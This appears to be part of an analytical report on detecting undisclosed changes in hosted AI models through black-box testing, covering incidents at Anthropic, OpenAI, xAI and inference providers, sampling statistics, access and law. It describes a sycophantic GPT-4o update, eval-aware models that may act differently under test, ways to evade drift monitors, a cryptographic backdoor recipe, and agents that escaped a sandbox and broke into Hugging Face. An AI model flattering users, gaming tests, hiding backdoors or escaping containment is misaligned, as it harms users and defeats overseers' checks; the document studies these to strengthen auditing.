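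On 26 March, Anthropic released an update to make it cheaper to resume old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning on every later turn as well. The assistant continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

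Most methods in the earlier sections would have missed this bug even if an observer had run them inside Claude Code, because they use a new conversation for each probe. To trigger it, an observer would have had to start a task, wait more than an hour and continue for several turns. The observer could then have tested for it by asking about a decision made earlier in the session. Even with full access to the code, Anthropic took over a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions.

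On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

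An observer should have been able to detect the new limit quickly by counting words, but word counts would not have shown the damage to coding quality. If the assistant had solved 70% of the observer's tasks before the edit and 67% after it, detecting that difference with 80% probability would have taken about 3,800 independent tasks in each period, and coding tasks are expensive to run.

The new prompt instruction arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor. An observer who followed only the newest model would have seen the combined effects of the new model and the new prompt. Opus 4.6 would have been a useful control, since its users got the new prompt without a new model.

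Public trackers that repeatedly test a coding assistant look for changes in the right place. Leshin and colleagues cite Margin Research's Claude Code Historical Performance Tracker as an example of a project that measures specific abilities over time, and note that such projects are usually too expensive to cover many models and providers. Anthropic says users helped it find the problems by using the product's feedback command and posting reproducible examples online. It doesn't mention any outside tracker.

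### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the problem was clear by Sunday. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

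The update combined several changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first, less detailed explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

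A general test for drift would very likely have detected the new weights if an observer had been able to run it on ChatGPT itself. Probes sent to a fixed API version might have missed them. However, OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and a sensitive test should raise an alarm for each of them, so the alarm in April wouldn't have shown that this update was worse than the others.

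A score for this behaviour would have been more useful. For example, an observer could state a mistaken opinion, ask whether the opinion is right, and count how often the model agrees. If agreement rose from 30% to 50%, asking about 90 questions before the change and 90 after would give the observer an 80% chance of detecting the rise, so one afternoon could be enough. The observer could also use Richter's betting test to track the score over time.

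OpenAI's checks before releasing the update did not include a test for sycophancy. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. An outside judge that rated how pleasant or supportive the answers were might also have approved the update.

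The rollback also shows why it helps to keep an old baseline. An observer would have seen one change with the new model, another with the Sunday prompt edit and a third with the rollback. A match between the answers after the rollback and those from before 24 April would have suggested that the company had restored the old version. An observer who replaced the baseline after each alarm could not have made that comparison. Even with the old baseline, an observer could have learned nothing from the answers about the rewards used in training.

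### Edits to Grok's instructions

Grok is the chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI let users see Grok's system prompt, so in February 2025 they were able to find an instruction in it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee on his staff for the edit and said the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

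Users found the exact cause by reading Grok's prompt rather than analysing its answers. Output tests could have shown that Grok had stopped citing certain sources, but it would have been hard to tell from them whether the cause was a new instruction, fine-tuning or a search filter.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who asked about a baseball player's salary got such a reply. The replies stopped within a few hours. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. The company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it published the statement.

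Counting the replies that mentioned South Africa would have been enough to detect this change, without a statistical test. Because one political subject suddenly appeared in every kind of conversation, outsiders could also make a good guess that the cause was a new instruction. They couldn't confirm it until xAI published a statement, which didn't give the wording of the edit or name the person responsible.

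xAI responded by publishing its prompts, but these did not reveal the cause of its next incident. On 7 July, an update to other code brought back some old instructions, and Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic replies. xAI noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours in all. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. It had removed and tested parts of the instructions to find the responsible lines, which included one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".

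Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that this line wasn't in the history of xAI's published prompts. An outsider relying on that history would have wrongly ruled out an old instruction as the cause.

According to xAI, the July instructions made Grok follow the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. An observer who asked only isolated, polite questions might have missed much of the change, and should also have tested replies within hostile threads. Probes sent to xAI's API might have missed all three incidents, because those incidents involved the version of Grok on X.

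### Changes that monitors flagged and providers confirmed

In these incidents, the outside evidence came mostly from users' complaints. The studies of live services described so far include only two confirmed cases in which a monitoring method raised the alarm.

In January 2026, B3IT flagged a change at Together AI's endpoint for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Chauvin and colleagues matched it to an entry in the provider's public changelog. On 29 January, Together AI had begun sending requests for that model to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with about twice as many parameters. B3IT detected a real change, but one so large that most of the methods in the earlier sections should have detected it too. A customer could have learned of it sooner by reading the changelog, since B3IT counted a change only after four days.

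Two other alarms in the same trial concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 at the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, according to its changelog, and the researchers suggest that the other two providers may have done the same. The changelog covers only Together AI's service, so these two cases remain unexplained, as do the other five in the trial.

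The other confirmed case occurred at Parasail in December 2025. After Stability Monitor flagged one of its endpoints, Parasail told Leshin and colleagues that a machine had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier. The monitor had detected a change unrelated to the model, but its result did not identify hardware as the cause. Leshin and colleagues don't report whether answers got better or worse.

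Four other providers, xAI, Fireworks, Lambda and Nebius, gave Chauvin and colleagues no details when asked about suspected changes in June and July 2025. The 37 changes in the logprob survey also remain unexplained. They may represent slightly fewer separate events, since two of them appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model.

Sometimes the data narrow down the cause without help from the provider. The survey found one change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service and none in a dated version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. If both companies were serving the same version, the cause was probably on Azure's side, but the published results don't establish that they were.

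The researchers learned about one change from an error message. On 24 September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through the OpenRouter gateway began to fail if they asked for fewer than 16 tokens. The probes ran hourly, so the researchers could date the new rule to between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC. The rule restricted what callers could request but didn't change how the model answered.

### How often outsiders found the change and the cause

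The cases above include 12 changes with a disclosed cause, not counting the new token limit:

| Changes | Did outside evidence show a change? | How the cause became known |
|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic serving bugs | Yes, through complaints | Anthropic's investigation |
| Three Claude Code changes | Yes, through complaints | Anthropic's investigation |
| GPT-4o update | Partly, alongside OpenAI's own signals | OpenAI's investigation |
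| Grok, February | Yes, through users | Users read the system prompt |
| Grok, May | Yes, through its public replies | xAI's statement |
| Grok, July | Yes, though xAI says that it noticed too | xAI's tests of its instructions |
| Together AI redirect | Yes, through B3IT | The provider's changelog |
| Parasail hardware switch | Yes, through Stability Monitor | The provider's reply |

Outside evidence showed that something had changed in 11 of the 12 cases and helped show it in the other. This count is generous because complaints about Claude didn't show that there were three separate faults in either year. The warning came from systematic measurement in only two cases. Outsiders found and proved the cause in only one, the February edit to Grok, by reading the prompt. Analysis of outputs alone didn't establish the cause in any of the 12 cases.

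The 11 out of 12 is not a detection rate, because companies mostly explain changes that have already attracted complaints, and changes that nobody noticed are missing from the list. The false-alarm rate of complaints is also unknown, and in both years Anthropic had trouble separating complaints from normal variation. The two surveys by Chauvin and colleagues didn't depend on complaints. Together they flagged 45 changes, one of which a provider's own records explain.

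## What measurement through an API cannot establish

Nobody found the cause of any of those 12 changes from outputs alone. Most outsiders, though, can study only outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that competing companies have become more secretive about their data and architectures, which makes black-box auditing more attractive. Testing through an API also has advantages, though each is narrower than it first appears.

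### The case for testing from outside

An observer with an API account can audit a system without the provider's help and without announcing it, but the provider controls the account. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour that would legally protect evaluators.

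API queries also test the whole system at once, including its prompt, filters and serving software. Documents about how a company built a model can't replace these tests because, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains, the same training data or training procedure can produce models that behave quite differently. However, the API may differ from the product people use, as the Claude Code and Grok incidents showed. An outsider also can't test the parts of the system separately. If a filter blocks every harmful answer a model writes, tests through the API would find nothing wrong, but the same model could be dangerous in another product that lacks the filter.

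An observer can reuse the same questions after a system is completely redesigned if its inputs and outputs keep the same form, but the questions may no longer cover what matters. If our shop replaces its assistant with an agent that can issue refunds, the boots question will still work, but it won't show whether the agent refunds the right customers.

An observer can put the same questions to several vendors' systems without knowing how they are designed. The comparison is fair only if the settings match, and vendors don't all offer the same settings. The observer may therefore be limited to tests that the most restrictive interface supports.

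### How many clean answers rule out a rare failure

Suppose an observer wants to show that an assistant gives dangerous advice in fewer than one answer in 10,000. The observer sends $n$ queries and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

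To show with 95% confidence that a system gives dangerous answers to fewer than one in 10,000 queries, an observer needs 29,956 queries without a dangerous answer. An observer who plans to allow one dangerous answer needs about 47,400.

At the GPT-4.1 prices that Chauvin and colleagues used, 30,000 questions of 50 tokens with answers of 150 tokens would cost about $59. Checking the answers is harder than paying for them. If the checker catches only 80% of dangerous answers, the observer needs about 37,500 queries instead of 30,000. If it also flags one in 1,000 safe answers as dangerous, people will have to read dozens of false alarms.

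The result applies only to the mix of questions that the observer sampled. Let $D(x)$ be the share of question $x$ in that mix, and $b(x)$ the probability of a dangerous answer to it. The 30,000 clean queries limit the average

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,b(x)$$

and not the risk for any particular question. Asking about boots 30,000 times would establish very little about anything else. Suppose our assistant gives wrong advice whenever a customer mentions an old type of gift card, and one customer in 50,000 does so. Even a perfect sample of 30,000 customer questions would have a 55% chance of containing no such question. The provider has records of real traffic, but an outsider usually has to guess at the mix.

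The system also has to stay the same while the observer collects answers. After an update, clean answers from the old version no longer count towards the limit for the new one. If requests tend to stay on one server, as they did in Anthropic's misrouting incident, 30,000 queries may provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones.

An observer who chooses each question in light of earlier answers may find a failure sooner, but the failure rate in such a search isn't the rate customers would see. Similarly, Charnock and colleagues argue that the results of tests for dangerous capabilities depend on the techniques an evaluator uses to draw out the behaviour, because sampling can't efficiently cover all possible inputs.

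### Triggers that no practical search can find

Some failures are rare because somebody has hidden them. A backdoor, for example, is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a random string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. An observer who tried a million a day would need about 572 years to try them all.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies this search mathematically for auditors who passively sample inputs, auditors who adapt their queries, and auditors with white-box access. Its lower bounds describe the worst case, in which a system meets the paper's definition of unobservable behaviour, and do not estimate how common such systems are.

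A malicious developer can make the search harder still by using cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. Using digital signatures, the company could plant a backdoor like this:

1. It creates a secret key for making signatures and a public key for checking them.
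2. It adds a component to the model that looks for a valid signature hidden in small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount.
3. If there is no valid signature, the model makes the same decision as the original model.
4. If there is one, the model makes whatever decision the company wants.

A company that trains a loan-approval model could secretly alter it to approve any application containing a valid digital signature, which requires a secret key to make. The company could charge customers for the small edits that add this signature to their applications. An auditor without the key can't feasibly make a valid signature, and so can't feasibly find any input on which the original and altered models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this under standard cryptographic assumptions, even for an auditor who can query both models.

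Suppose the company replaces the bank's unaltered model with the altered one. Drift monitoring would not detect the change, even if the bank had a perfect baseline and sent as many queries as any computer could feasibly handle.

In two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues planted backdoors that no efficient method can find, even with access to the weights and training data. They tampered only with the random numbers used in training. An operator may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to each input, but only if the operator knows a limit on how much the trigger alters the input.

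These proofs concern classifiers, and they show what a malicious developer could do, not what any company has done. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors by how an attacker installs them. Cryptographic backdoors require the attacker to modify the model directly or control the randomness in its training. One construction from 2024 builds cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data doesn't get the same protection. This distinction does little to reassure an outside auditor who distrusts the provider, because the provider controls the weights.

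### Probes that look like tests

A provider may recognise test questions and send them to a better model, and a model may behave differently when a query looks like a test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe models as increasingly "eval-aware". They cite *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025), whose title states its main finding. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently during it, but an auditor can't assume that it will act the same.

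If a model can recognise tests, a drift monitor could miss an update that changes the model's ordinary answers but not its test answers. An update that made the model better at recognising tests could also raise its scores without improving the answers customers get. Recognition need not cause false alarms, because the monitor compares test results with earlier test results.

The cheapest monitors are among the easiest for a provider to recognise, because they repeat unusual queries, such as the letter "x" sent every hour. Chauvin and colleagues accept that a provider could give consistent responses to these queries, or store the log probabilities and return them again after an update. They argue that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would hurt the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

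An observer could hide the probes among varied, ordinary-looking questions, but drift monitoring depends on repeating the same questions, which makes the probes easier to detect. The rank test of Zhu and colleagues avoids repetition but needs a trusted local copy of the model.

Goyal and colleagues measured how hard it is to detect a developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated this developer, who substituted the nearest input with the opposite label and similar confidence. The auditor, a small neural network, had to tell honest responses from substituted ones.

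An auditor that saw only the classifier's label had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. The auditor can't tell from a plausible label which input produced it. On average, seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, and seeing its internal layers added about 0.11 more. The layer closest to the input was one of the most useful, probably because it retains details that later layers discard. Text answers contain more information about the input than a single label does, so these figures may not apply to chatbots.

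### What the interface withholds

Even an honest provider can make monitoring harder by limiting what the API accepts or returns. The 16-token minimum that appeared on GPT-4.1 models in September 2025 applied to requests through OpenRouter, and Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests. The minimum didn't prevent anyone from using either logprob monitoring or B3IT, but if every reply used all 16 tokens, it would raise the annual cost of an hourly logprob request from $0.14 to about $1.70 and the cost of B3IT from $2.20 to about $26.

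Missing log probabilities are a bigger obstacle because the logprob method cannot work without them. Hidden reasoning can also block B3IT, the text-only alternative. Chauvin and colleagues ran into this at two endpoints, both serving OpenAI's open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock. An observer could still use a test for longer texts to compare the visible answers, but it would cost more.

Hidden reasoning also limits what an observer can conclude from an answer. Suppose our assistant used to look up the returns policy and reason from it, but after an update it guesses from memory. If both versions answer "30 days", an observer cannot tell them apart from that answer, although the new version will probably answer incorrectly once the policy changes.

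### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. It gave input/output auditing as an example. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated and argues for much deeper access.

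They argue, in part, that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The calculation with 30,000 queries is consistent with this, because its guarantee holds only if the sampled questions represent real use and the system stays the same.

They also argue that models with similar outputs can differ internally in important ways. A model may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't reliably reveal the bias, because a language model's explanations often don't match how it reached its answer. This is a practical version of the problem with the two boots assistants, which no one could tell apart by their answers.

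White-box access can reveal some of these differences. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for examples. White-box access also lets the auditor use a classifier to check whether the model's activations contain information about the user's politics. If the classifier finds none, that is stronger evidence that the model won't flatter users in this way.

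An auditor who sees only that a model refuses to help with a crime can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can undo that training, so a model that has the knowledge could become dangerous if someone stole its weights or if the provider let customers fine-tune it.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that white-box tools are imperfect. They also say that some black-box attacks on language models are as good as white-box ones, and that the two kinds tend to find different failures.

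*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more favourable to black-box audits, claiming that their results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee is too strong if a provider or model can recognise a test. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, though, because this one also accepts that auditors often need more than black-box access. For instance, much of American law considers a developer's intent, which auditors can't determine from the trained model.

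Goyal and colleagues turned the disagreement into an experiment. They varied the auditor's access, data and computing power on three tasks, one of which was the substituted-response task described above. The value of access depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Without internal layers | With internal layers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large auditing model | Error usually falls by only 0.01–0.03 |
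| Detect substituted responses | AUC of 0.50 from labels, about 0.58 with raw scores | About 0.69 on average |
| Detect lies by a language model | AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts | 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer |

The gap between two groups is a difference between two average outputs, so looking inside the classifier adds little. In lie detection, however, access to the model's internals helped more than extra transcripts. With one internal layer and 100 transcripts, the auditor reached 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 transcripts and no layers.

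However, the lie detectors were much less reliable on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on others. For one kind, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. The training lies came from models that had been told to deceive, and the detectors may have learned to recognise signs of that instruction. An auditor with access to activations could therefore be very confident in a wrong conclusion.

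These experiments suggest that no single level of access suits every audit, but the evidence is limited. The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs each, and none of the three tasks involved detecting drift. The results also depend on the auditing models Goyal and colleagues tried, and a better method might achieve more with the same access.

### What more access would buy

An outsider monitoring drift could ask for several things short of the weights. The simplest is a change log, which can give the date of a change and the provider's explanation. A public log confirmed B3IT's alarm at Together AI. But Chishti and colleagues note that providers rarely give version identifiers or detailed notices, and that release notes tend to describe general improvements. A log's reliability also depends on the company that writes it.

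Log probabilities would make small changes cheaper to detect, if providers accepted the risk of revealing details of their models' architecture.

Hardware attestation provides evidence about what a machine is running. A chip with a built-in secret key computes and signs a short digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. If the provider includes the model's weights in the fingerprint, a customer can check whether they have changed without seeing them. The check doesn't cover components on other machines, such as a document index, unless the provider attests those too.

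A cryptographic proof of inference goes further by tying a particular answer to a particular set of weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that those weights produced the answer. zkLLM, a method from 2024, does this with zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing else about the weights. According to Chauvin and colleagues, each proof is about 200 kilobytes and takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far too slow to prove every answer on a busy service. TOPLOC, from 2025, needs much less computation because it uses a form of hashing that gives similar data similar codes. Like zkLLM, it needs the provider's cooperation.

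An auditor could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the answers arrive. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, 29 proofs would have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. The provider would also have to commit in advance to the random numbers used to generate its answers. Otherwise it could search for random numbers that make the advertised model give the cheaper model's answer.

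| Added access | Known cost | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | Little beyond staff time | Record every change accurately |
| Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Return them through the API |
| Hardware attestation | Depends on the provider's chips and engineering | Run the service on suitable chips and publish the expected fingerprint |
| Proof of inference | Several minutes per proof with zkLLM; much less with TOPLOC | Commit to the weights and generate proofs |
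| Weights and activations | A secure site or a specially built API | Let auditors run their own tests |

Attestation and proofs of inference would establish whether the weights have changed, which output tests can't do. Neither can show that the weights were safe to begin with. If the model already had a backdoor when the provider committed to the weights, every later proof would be valid even though the backdoor remained.

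Access to the weights allows the widest range of tests, but providers worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their tests through a special API that never releases the weights, or work at the company's offices. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that access to model internals, source code and training data is still highly limited.

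Working inside a company doesn't guarantee full access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Although the researchers had evidence that no API customer could get, they couldn't query the main model involved, so they lacked the basic black-box access that customers normally have.

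### What the law requires

The Hugging Face incident didn't trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The law wouldn't require a provider to report that it had quietly made our shop's assistant less accurate.

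SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. This is the closest the law comes to requiring developers to disclose model changes, but it probably doesn't cover most of the changes that monitors look for, such as an edited system prompt, a new chip or an updated document index.

Other laws require audits or monitoring without requiring providers to announce each change. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. If the tool changed the day after its audit, the result could describe a system that no longer exists. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, once that part of the law applies. The FRONTIER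 Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of frontier AI companies.

The law can also limit what auditors see. The risk assessment section of California's privacy law doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires audits to protect confidential information. Goyal and colleagues suggest that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. A company that refuses to reveal its model's internals might then have to allow more queries. Based on their results, this exchange would work well for measuring differences between groups, but no number of queries would expose substituted labels.
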